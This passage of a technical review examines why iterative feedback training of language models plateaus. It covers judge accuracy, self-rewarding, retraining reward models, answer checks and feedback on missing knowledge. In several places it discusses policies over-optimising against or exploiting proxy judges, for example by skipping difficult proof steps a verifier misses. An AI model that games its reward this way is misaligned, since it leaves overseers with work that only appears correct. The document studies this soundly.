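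The user tests were a poor safeguard because they, like the new reward, depended on what users liked at the time. A shared bias could therefore be mistaken for progress, as with GPT-4's double role in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so the case does not show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

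### Judges on difficult questions

Chat preferences have no single right answer, so a judge's errors are hard to count. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *JudgeBench* by using questions with known solutions. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs covering academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Because one model wrote both answers, judges could not rely on differences in style.

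Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and was counted as right only if it favoured the correct answer overall. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, reached 80.9%.

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a 50% baseline for guessing, but under the two-order rule that baseline fits only a judge that picks an answer arbitrarily and keeps its choice when the order is swapped. A judge that guessed afresh each time would get both orders right in only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o's score may therefore reflect inconsistency as much as an inability to tell which answer is better. Reward models score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them, which is partly why their scores of 59–64% look better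 next to those of the language models.

All these judges are from early 2025 or before, and current models are much stronger, but the differences between subjects are still informative. At its highest setting, o3-mini was right on all 42 programming pairs and 87.5% of the mathematics pairs, but on only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, which include physics and chemistry. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning pairs and less than 5 on knowledge pairs. More thinking helps a judge find a faulty step, but it may not help if the judge never learned the relevant fact.

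Studies from 2026 suggest that stronger judges still make mistakes on long solutions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares a cheaper proof verifier with GPT-5.4. Manual inspection of the 17 cases where they disagreed found GPT-5.4 right in 13 and the verifier right in 4. In ten of its errors, the verifier had accepted a proof that left out an important step. Errors that mostly go in one direction are systematic, and a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to skip the difficult steps.

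*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also describes verification as difficult, because a judge has to find the error in a proof that looks plausible and decide how many marks to deduct. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives a sense of how much a better judge could add. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, a perfect judge choosing among the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard could pick a successful one for 98.9% of tasks. A single policy would produce fewer successful attempts for its judge to choose from. Standard language model judges often give competing complex solutions the same score, so they cannot choose between them.

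### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a completed sudoku takes seconds to check but much longer to solve. Tan and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models by having four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs of answers. Each cell below gives the solving score, then the judging score, as percentages.

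| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. They were better at judging than solving in mathematics but worse in programming, where finding a subtle bug in someone else's code may be harder than writing a working program. The programming scores come from only 42 pairs, but all four models show the same pattern. A judge chooses between two answers and can score well by luck more easily than a solver can, so equal percentages do not mean equal skill.

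In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found a strong connection between whether a judge can answer a question and how well it grades other models' answers to it. A judge can agree well with human annotators on average and still struggle on the questions it could not answer itself. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

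A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in later rounds. Feedback first removes the errors that the judge can recognise. The remaining errors are increasingly on questions that the judge cannot answer either, so its accuracy on the comparisons that could still improve the policy can fall well below its average. A judge may therefore pass a general benchmark even when its feedback can hardly improve a particular policy any further.

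### When the model judges itself

A policy that serves as its own judge can improve only if it recognises good answers better than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is how much average quality rises when the model uses its own judgments to select among its answers. When the gap is zero, training on the selected answers brings no gain.

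How the gap closes depends on the type of error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) adopts the simplest case, in which the judge only labels each answer correct or incorrect. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and a random 30% of incorrect ones. Of the accepted answers, 67% are correct. If the policy learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly and the judge's error rates stay the same, the next two rounds raise its accuracy to 86% and 95%. The gains shrink only because few wrong answers are left.

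Suppose instead that 40% of the policy's answers are correct, 40% are wrong in a way the judge always detects, and 20% are wrong in a way it never detects. One round removes every detectable error and raises accuracy to 67%. The judge then accepts every answer, so the gap is zero even though a third of the answers are still wrong. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank towards zero within a few rounds of self-improvement.

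Such blind spots are likely when the same model writes the answers and judges them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs on JudgeBench, but in only 44.8% of the pairs that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. GPT-4o did about equally badly on both sets, so judging their own answers may reduce some models' accuracy more than others'.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of what self-training can achieve without outside information, which it calls sharpening. The model may already give its best answer some of the time, and training makes it do so more reliably. In the simplest version, the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, log π(y | x). Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

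new π(y | x) ∝ (old π(y | x))^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each step squares every probability and then rescales the results. A model that splits its answers 60 to 40 moves to 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4. Accuracy rises from 60% to almost 100% if the more likely answer is correct, and falls from 40% to almost zero if it is wrong. Over many questions, this self-training ends with accuracy close to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was correct at the start.

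Huang and colleagues analysed a single application of this process. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds. They bound the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure of its favourite answer after T rounds, meaning that it gives that answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

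(1 / (γ × δ × √n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2)],

where n is the number of training pairs per round. The starting model enters through κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its favourite answer, so an unsure model has a high κ₀. The number c is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival.

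Only the last term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, the expression in square brackets equals 17.1 after one round, and 12.1, 10.6 and 10.2 after the next three. The remaining error is a floor that developers can lower by using more pairs per round but not by adding rounds. Fu and colleagues point out that this matches experiments in which early rounds bring most of the improvement.

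Further rounds can at most halve the theorem's bound. Because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the term that further rounds remove is never larger than the floor. The theorem also assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout and that the model can represent the ideal policy.

Above all, the theorem concerns the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers. A model certain of a wrong explanation, such as that air bubbles make ice float, satisfies it as well as a model certain of the right one. The theorem is also only loosely linked to practice. The paper cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues, among others, for an early rise followed by a plateau, but their run ended while scores were still climbing. Their model had also learned to grade from human examples, so its reward contained outside information that a log-probability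 lacks.

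## Do the gains resume when the judge is updated or replaced?

If a judge's errors stop the gains, a better judge should restart them. Experiments largely support this, because a policy usually reaches a higher level with an updated judge than with the old one. But the new gains also shrink from round to round, even when the judge almost never makes a mistake. An inaccurate judge can therefore lower the level at which a policy stops improving, but it can't be the only reason the gains level off.

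The ideal experiment would be to train a policy until it stops improving, then change only the judge and continue training. Researchers rarely do exactly this. Most update the judge in every round, whether or not the policy has levelled off, and often change the training data at the same time.

### Retraining the reward model in every round

Wolf and colleagues used a simulation, which let them repeat the process many times. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold judge with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold judge marked the better answer in each pair, and the team trained a new proxy judge on these labels. Most of the proxies had 70 million parameters. They then used PPO to train the policy on the proxy's scores for 6,000 steps. Every run had four rounds, and they repeated most configurations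 with eight random seeds.

In the most successful configuration, each round restarted from the original supervised fine-tuned policy. This allows a clean comparison of judges, because only the reward model changed between rounds, while the starting point and amount of training stayed the same.

The new judges helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 and eventually became negative, whereas in the fourth round it stayed positive even at large divergences. The proxy's scores also moved closer to the gold judge's. But the improvements shrank, most configurations gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

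The results depended heavily on how the team used data from earlier rounds. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did better than the first-round model, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best. Sampling a fixed number of comparisons from all rounds was only slightly better than using the newest ones, which suggests that pooling helps mainly by adding data. Averaging the scores of all the proxies so far did not beat using the latest one. That changed with larger proxies of 160 million parameters, for which averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling by the fourth round.

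The size of the pool, which grew from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, may explain part of the flattening. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, roughly as Aouad and colleagues found for their smallest reward model, the three updates add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Equal batches would then bring shrinking gains however good the labels were. The first judge was probably also very weak, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The early updates may therefore have corrected unusually large errors.

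Gains may not resume under a better judge, even if the old judge caused the problem. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last round's policy instead of starting over, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had lost much of their variety. Starting each round from a blend of the old starting policy and the newly trained one produced steady improvement but did not match the results of starting over.

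### What a plateau means when the gold judge supplies the labels

The gold judge in this simulation both labelled the comparisons and measured the results. The labels therefore contained no mistakes by the evaluation's standard, so rater error cannot explain why the gains flattened.

Two possible explanations remain. The proxies may have been too small, or had too little data, to copy the gold judge accurately. Or the policy, with 410 million parameters, may have nearly reached the best it could do in 6,000 steps from the same starting point. The over-optimisation left in the fourth round suggests that the proxies were the limit. But the gains also shrank as the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, as one would expect if the proxies' errors were the main obstacle at first and the policy's own limits were the main obstacle later. Training the policy directly on the gold judge's scores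 would show how much the proxies' remaining errors reduced the gains.

The simulation also hides any flaws in the gold judge. Human raters are less consistent than the gold judge, so updates might produce smaller gains in practice than in the simulation.

### Retraining a judge without new labels

Updating a judge usually means collecting new comparisons, but part of the benefit may be available without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses the drop in a reward model's accuracy once the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

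Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with new weights. Each pair gets the weight

w = (π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)) / (π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)),

where π_start is the policy that wrote the stored answers and π_now is the current one.

Suppose the starting policy answered the question about floating ice with A 45% of the time, B 45%, C 5% and D 5%. The current policy gives A 2% of the time, B 1%, C 37% and D 60%. A stored comparison of A and B now has a weight of about 0.001, while a stored comparison of C and D has a weight of about 89. The reward model therefore learns almost entirely from the few old comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers.

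In experiments on summarisation and chatbot conversations, alternating between this correction and further policy training gave better results than ordinary PPO or DPO. This suggests that a judge gets worse over the rounds partly because its training makes poor use of the existing labels. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of explicit and implicit preference models also supported this conclusion.

The correction becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues derive a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. With a largest weight of 89, the same guarantee would take nearly 8,000 times as many comparisons as with weights of 1. Real answers can be hundreds of words long, so their weights can be much more extreme. Raising the weights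 to a power below 1 evens them out but adds some bias. No weighting can help if the starting policy never produced anything like the current answers.

### A proxy judge that learns from an expert

Ye and Benton came closer to the ideal experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In part of their work, they trained a policy on a proxy judge's scores until an expert's scores fell, then collected the expert's feedback on new answers, updated the proxy and continued training. They tested short stories as well as the research plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for Claude Opus 4.5. For the stories, Qwen3-8B was both the policy and the initial proxy judge, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert.

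Direct training on the expert's scores, which run from 0 to 100, raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The pair measured every other judge by the share of this gain that it achieved:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score from direct training − starting score).

| Judge used in training | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, never updated | 8% | 39% |
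| Proxy, updated through its prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Proxy, fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | About 80–100% | 100% |

The prompt updates gave the proxy a new scoring guide or new examples of the expert's assessments. For stories, the first scoring guide brought most of the improvement, and later ones added little. Ye and Benton suspect that a judge becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it. Even after new feedback, the proxy generally agreed with the expert less than it had before training began. Asking the expert about the answers on which the proxy was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking answers at random. For research plans, updating the prompt was no better than leaving it unchanged.

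Fine-tuning worked much better. In the largest version for stories, the proxy learned from 20,000 expert assessments at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps, and the policy recovered the full gain. With 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps, the policy recovered about 80%. The written criticism seems to have mattered more than the scores, since a proxy that learned from the criticism alone did as well as one that learned from both, given the same number of assessments.

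A proxy that learned only the expert's scores did much worse, even with as much data as the largest version. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but each time the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps. Regular updates are evidently not enough if the judge is easy to exploit. A score-only judge may be easier to exploit because it can rely on superficial features, while a judge that has to write out its criticism must find support for its score in the story.

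The strongest evidence for the judge explanation comes from a smaller test. Ye and Benton saved the fine-tuned proxy from each round and used each one to train a new copy of the original Qwen policy. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well close to the starting policy, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better. The policies trained with the second and third proxies recovered the full gain, but the one trained with the first did not. The first proxy had learned only from the original policy's stories, so feedback on later stories had raised the level a policy could reach.

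### Predicting whether a judge can still help

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to tell in advance whether a proxy would be useful. For a small training step of size η, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

η × average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage).

The advantage is the proxy's score relative to the average for that prompt, as in GRPO. Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40 points. If the proxy gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the average product of expert score and advantage is (70 + 60 − 50 − 40) / 4 = 10, and training should help. If it gives +1 to the first and last stories instead, and −1 to the other two, the average is (70 − 60 − 50 + 40) / 4 = 0, and training should change nothing.

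This helps in choosing between similar judges, but during training the formula mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. A likely reason is that policies sometimes changed abruptly, for instance by becoming incoherent or far too wordy. A judge that agrees with the expert on the current policy's answers may still miss the mistakes a later policy makes.

### Training directly on the expert's scores

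Even with the expert as the judge, the gains did not continue indefinitely. With continued training, the policies began producing nearly the same answer again and again, a failure called mode collapse. Ye and Benton stopped these runs by hand when the collapse became too severe and treated the score at that point as the maximum. Recovering 100% of the gain therefore means matching the score at a stopping point that the researchers chose.

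The expert was both the judge in training and the measure of success, so a mismatch between the two cannot explain why training had to stop. The expert's way of judging may still have contributed, because it read one story at a time and could not mark a story down for resembling hundreds of others. The Qwen runs also had no KL penalty to help preserve variety.

The study covers only two tasks and two sets of models, with one or two seeds for each method. Runs with the same data but different seeds varied considerably, although Ye and Benton consider the differences between methods larger. The study also used a language model as a simplified stand-in for human experts. That model was stronger than the policies it assessed, so the results do not settle whether an expert's feedback would keep improving a policy that had become better than the expert.

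### Judges that check the final answer

In mathematics, developers can replace the judge altogether with an automatic check of the final answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), used such a check to train Llama-2-70B-chat. For GSM8K, the policy wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems in every round, and the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The model then trained on the sum of two losses:

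loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen solution) / length of chosen solution.

The second term rewards imitation of the correct solution, which stops that solution's probability from falling, as it can with DPO alone. On the first round's pairs, ordinary DPO reached 61.8% and the combined loss reached 73.1%, a larger improvement than any later round produced.

The team used the same method for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and for MATH, which contains competition problems.

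| Test accuracy (%) | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

The gains shrank on all three tests. On GSM8K, the successive gains were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, and the last is well within the sampling error of about 1.5 points for a difference between two scores. The judge applied the same rule as the test, so the shrinking gains cannot be due to the judge diverging from what the test measured.

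The judge was an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. The round-four model also still had room to improve on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose to 88.7% when it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the policy began to run out of mistakes to learn from, and the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. This shortage cannot fully explain why the gains level off, since each round still produced 55,000–60,000 pairs for GSM8K and about 75,000 for MATH. Pang and colleagues suspect that reusing the same problems in every round limited the gains. Generating more pairs from the original policy helped less than running a new round. On GSM8K, doubling the number of pairs raised first-round accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while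 a second round raised it to 78.0%.

Gains can also resume when the judge stays the same. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems with an exact-answer check. Progress had almost stopped after three rounds. The team then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and later 1.2, which made the solutions more varied, and the model improved further. Over all six rounds, its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. The team did not do a matching run at the original temperature, so some of the later gain could have come from more training. Pang and colleagues also raised the temperature in their last two GSM8K rounds, but their gains still faded.

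### Improving the policy and the judge together

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues updated both the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge, a process reward model that scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In each of three rounds, DeepSeek-V3 checked the steps in about 7,500 new solutions from the policy, and the team trained the judge on these checks before using it to select the next training pairs. They tested the judge on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds mistakes in mathematical solutions.

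| Average score | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, four mathematics tests | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| Judge, ProcessBench | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

Both models kept improving, and the policy gained more in the third round than in the second. But about three-quarters of the third-round gain came from one test, Minerva Math, where accuracy rose from 28.7% to 34.2%. On the other three tests together, the policy gained 6.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points in successive rounds, the usual pattern of shrinking gains.

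The judge's progress was also uneven, and it got better at finding mistakes mainly on the easier problems. Its score rose from 66.4 to 83.8 on GSM8K solutions and from 72.9 to 81.1 on MATH solutions, but it hardly changed on the two sets of olympiad-level problems (73.0 to 73.6 and 81.8 to 81.5).

When the team used the judges to help choose among many answers from the same policy, each new judge raised accuracy by only about a third of a point on average over the previous one. Without a matching run with a fixed judge, it is hard to say how much the updates contributed to the policy's progress.

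*VeriFine* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that reasons about physical situations. Its developers used each round's mistakes to refine the judge before the next round. Under a fixed evaluator, the policy's score rose from 60.56 to 67.70, 70.59 and 71.61, gains of 7.14, 2.89 and 1.02 points. The judge also selected the training examples, which in the first round added 3.67 points over random selection, about half of that round's gain. A good judge can therefore help by finding useful examples as well as by scoring answers correctly.

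An updated judge may improve most on the comparisons that a stronger policy needs. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes tasks, another solves them and a third judges the solutions, with all three adapting to one another. The judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose only from 92.61% to 93.95%, but the gain was largest on hard comparisons. These matter most once the policy rarely gives an obviously bad answer, so a small rise in average accuracy can understate how much an updated judge helps in later rounds.

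Developers also have to choose what data to update the judge on. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) favours comparisons between answers from the updated policy and its predecessor, which reflect how the policy is changing. Using these comparisons alone made the reward model slightly worse, though it harmed the policy less. Their value also depends on the new policy being better. Near a plateau, the two policies' answers are about equally good, so labels that always favour the newer policy would be mostly noise.

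### Training a model to judge itself

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model became a slightly better judge as a side effect of learning to write better answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the judging directly. The same model answers prompts, judges the answers, and acts as a meta-judge that decides which of two judgments of the same answer is more accurate.

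In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the team picked the answer whose scores varied most, because this indicated the most uncertainty in the judging. The meta-judge then compared pairs of judgments of that answer. The team presented each pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins in the position the meta-judge chose more often. For example, if it chose the first judgment 60 times out of 100, a win in first position would count 0.4 and a win in second position 0.6. The team used these results to give each judgment a chess-style rating, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments became a DPO pair.

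For comparison, the team trained a second model the same way but without the judgment pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Before the first round, both models were at 25.47%.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs only | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Answer and judgment pairs | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

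The model without judge training gained only 0.62 points in the fourth round, while the model with it gained 3.99. This looks like a delayed plateau, and longer answers do not explain it because both models' answers stayed near 2,000 characters. But the final difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the errors are independent, and each curve appears to come from a single run. The team used judgment pairs only in the first two rounds, so the largest advantage appeared two rounds after judge training ended. Its connection with better judging is therefore indirect.

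A meta-judge that is the same model as the judge has the same blind spots, but an outside check can correct the resulting errors. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to judge the safety of its own answers from a much stronger judge's verdicts. It agreed with about 89% of those verdicts after roughly 100 training steps, and agreement continued to rise. In mathematics, a rule-based check replaced the stronger judge. After training, choosing among eight solutions using the model's own verdicts was 2.0 to 8.6 points more accurate than the average single solution.

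Gains also shrink when the judge itself is trained repeatedly. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports four rounds of training for a judge of answers about images. The judge's performance on two benchmarks improved by about 10% on average in the first round and about 3% in each later one. The share of generated examples that passed the filter for training rose from 19% to 43% over the same period, but this larger supply of usable data did not return the gains to their first-round size.

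A stronger judge may also matter little if the policy cannot use its feedback. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters did only marginally better with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters than when it judged itself. The method draws more detailed rewards from a judge than a single score for each answer, which may compensate for a weaker judge. The comparison covers only one small policy and does not test whether a larger judge could restart progress after a plateau.

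## Can feedback make up for missing knowledge in mathematics and science?

Feedback can help a model use knowledge it already has, and can sometimes help it combine familiar steps into a method it has never carried out. Feedback rarely supplies a missing fact unless the training text contains it. Xu and colleagues' second explanation for the plateau is a lack of knowledge in fields such as mathematics and science, but this explanation does not distinguish between these cases.

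### Missing facts, missing methods and unused knowledge

To work out what share of an iceberg lies below the surface of the sea, a model needs two facts, the density of ice (about 917 kg/m³) and the density of seawater (about 1,025 kg/m³). It also needs a method. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the share is 917 / 1,025, or about 89%.

A model may fail to work out what share of an iceberg is under water for different reasons. It may not know the density of seawater and use that of fresh water instead, which gives 92%. It may know the densities of ice and seawater but not how to calculate the share from them. Or it may know everything it needs but combine it correctly in only one attempt out of 50. A judge that only marks the answer wrong gives the same feedback in each case, although the remedies differ.

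Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model may recall where Oasis played its first concert but be unable to name the band that played its first concert at that club.

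GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much harder to recall.

The gap is wider because the two standards differ. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded in at least one of two tests, but as known only if it succeeded in four out of four. Wikipedia is a common source of pretraining data, so the share of stored facts could be much lower in specialised science. Larger models stored more, which suggests that LLaMA2-chat-13b, the model Xu and colleagues trained, was missing more facts than GPT-5.

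*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why reasoning helps even with simple factual questions. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the correct answer easier to retrieve. But if the model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Favouring reasoning that contained no invented facts improved accuracy, so a judge that checks intermediate facts could help a model recall what it has stored.

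### Why scores and preferences mostly reweight existing answers

A score or preference only marks which of the policy's own answers training should make more or less likely, without adding a new answer.

In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, but language models give almost every text some probability. With β = 0.1, an answer that starts at a probability of one in a million and earns a reward 1 point higher than every other answer would rise to about 2%. The main obstacle is therefore that the policy has to produce the answer before a judge can reward it.

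If each sample has a chance p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer among n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance p that one answer is correct | 8 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% |

In a round with 20,000 prompts and 8 samples each, about 18,800 prompts would yield at least one correct answer if each sample had a 30% chance of being correct, but only about 160 would if the chance were 0.1%. Feedback is therefore scarcest on the questions where the model most needs to improve. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shortage is particularly severe when a domain or style of reasoning is new to the model.

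When every answer is wrong, GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards provides no training signal, but a judge that ranks the answers still does. This can help if the top-ranked answer is closer to a correct solution, but the judge may rank the most convincing wrong answer highest, especially in subjects where it often misjudges answers.

Training on one set of prompts can also raise p on others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics problems scored by an automatic check with reinforcement learning on chat prompts scored by a reward model. The chat training improved mathematics scores nearly as much as the mathematics training did. Chat feedback is unlikely to have taught the models much mathematics, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities they already had.

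### What a written judgment can add

If a model gives the density of seawater as 1,000 kg/m³, a written judgment can include the missing fact that it is about 1,025. Contrastive unlikelihood training would only make "1,000" less likely, whereas training on a corrected answer makes "1,025" more likely.

Some methods train a model on the question, a critique of the first answer and a revised answer together. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

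A newer approach, self-distillation, uses the model as its own teacher. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes its first attempts more like its second attempts, so that it no longer needs the critique. Suppose the model gives "1,025" a probability of 2% from the question alone and 80% after reading the critique. Training raises the 2% towards 80%, so the model learns the content of the critique.

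Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback by training one model with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards, one by self-distillation from a reference solution, and one by self-distillation from a critique of each step in the model's own reasoning. The critique worked best, beating GRPO by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. They found that it changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. A reference solution already shows how to solve the problem, so the critique's advantage over it probably comes more from this precision than from extra knowledge.

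Self-distillation can also plateau. According to *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), learning eventually stops if the teacher that reads the critiques stays fixed while the student improves. The paper's method therefore trains the teacher too, using the results of the student's attempts. On science and programming tasks, this did better than earlier self-distillation methods and reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

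Even a perfect critique covers only a small part of a subject. Learning the density of seawater won't help a model recall the boiling point of ethanol, so a thousand critiques may fill only about a thousand factual gaps. A method, such as checking that units match, can help with many more questions.

### When models do not use good feedback

Self-distillation works only if the model answers better after reading a critique. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make full use of high-quality feedback. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks included AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (advanced science questions), general knowledge and multiplication.

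After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt, up to ten attempts in total. The team did not retrain the models, so the experiment measures how well they use feedback in a prompt, not how much they learn from it.

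The solvers improved quickly over the first two to four attempts, then more slowly. The team compared the solvers' accuracy with the level they would have reached if they had used all the feedback, after allowing for faulty feedback. Even the best models remained 15–25% below that level on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

Detailed feedback still helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and 85.9% with the simpler kind. These GPQA scores are less impressive than they look, because the questions normally have four options. Random guessing would find the right one within ten attempts about 94% of the time, more often than Maverick did with the simpler feedback. On other multiple-choice tests, models returned to the same one or two options even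 after being told that these were wrong.

To find out why errors remained, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the two Claude solvers' failures on four of the tasks. In 62.8–100% of these failures, depending on the task and solver, the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver did not use it properly. Most of the rest involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

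The team found no clear link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also failed on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

One multiplication task comes close to testing whether feedback can make up for a missing method. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model scored above 20% when the task required unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic. The feedback on the hexadecimal version was also less reliable, which explains part of the difference.

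If a model still answers wrongly after reading a critique, its second attempt is a poor example to train on. A corrected answer from a stronger model avoids this problem. The solver models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer models may use feedback better.

### Do automatic checks teach new skills?

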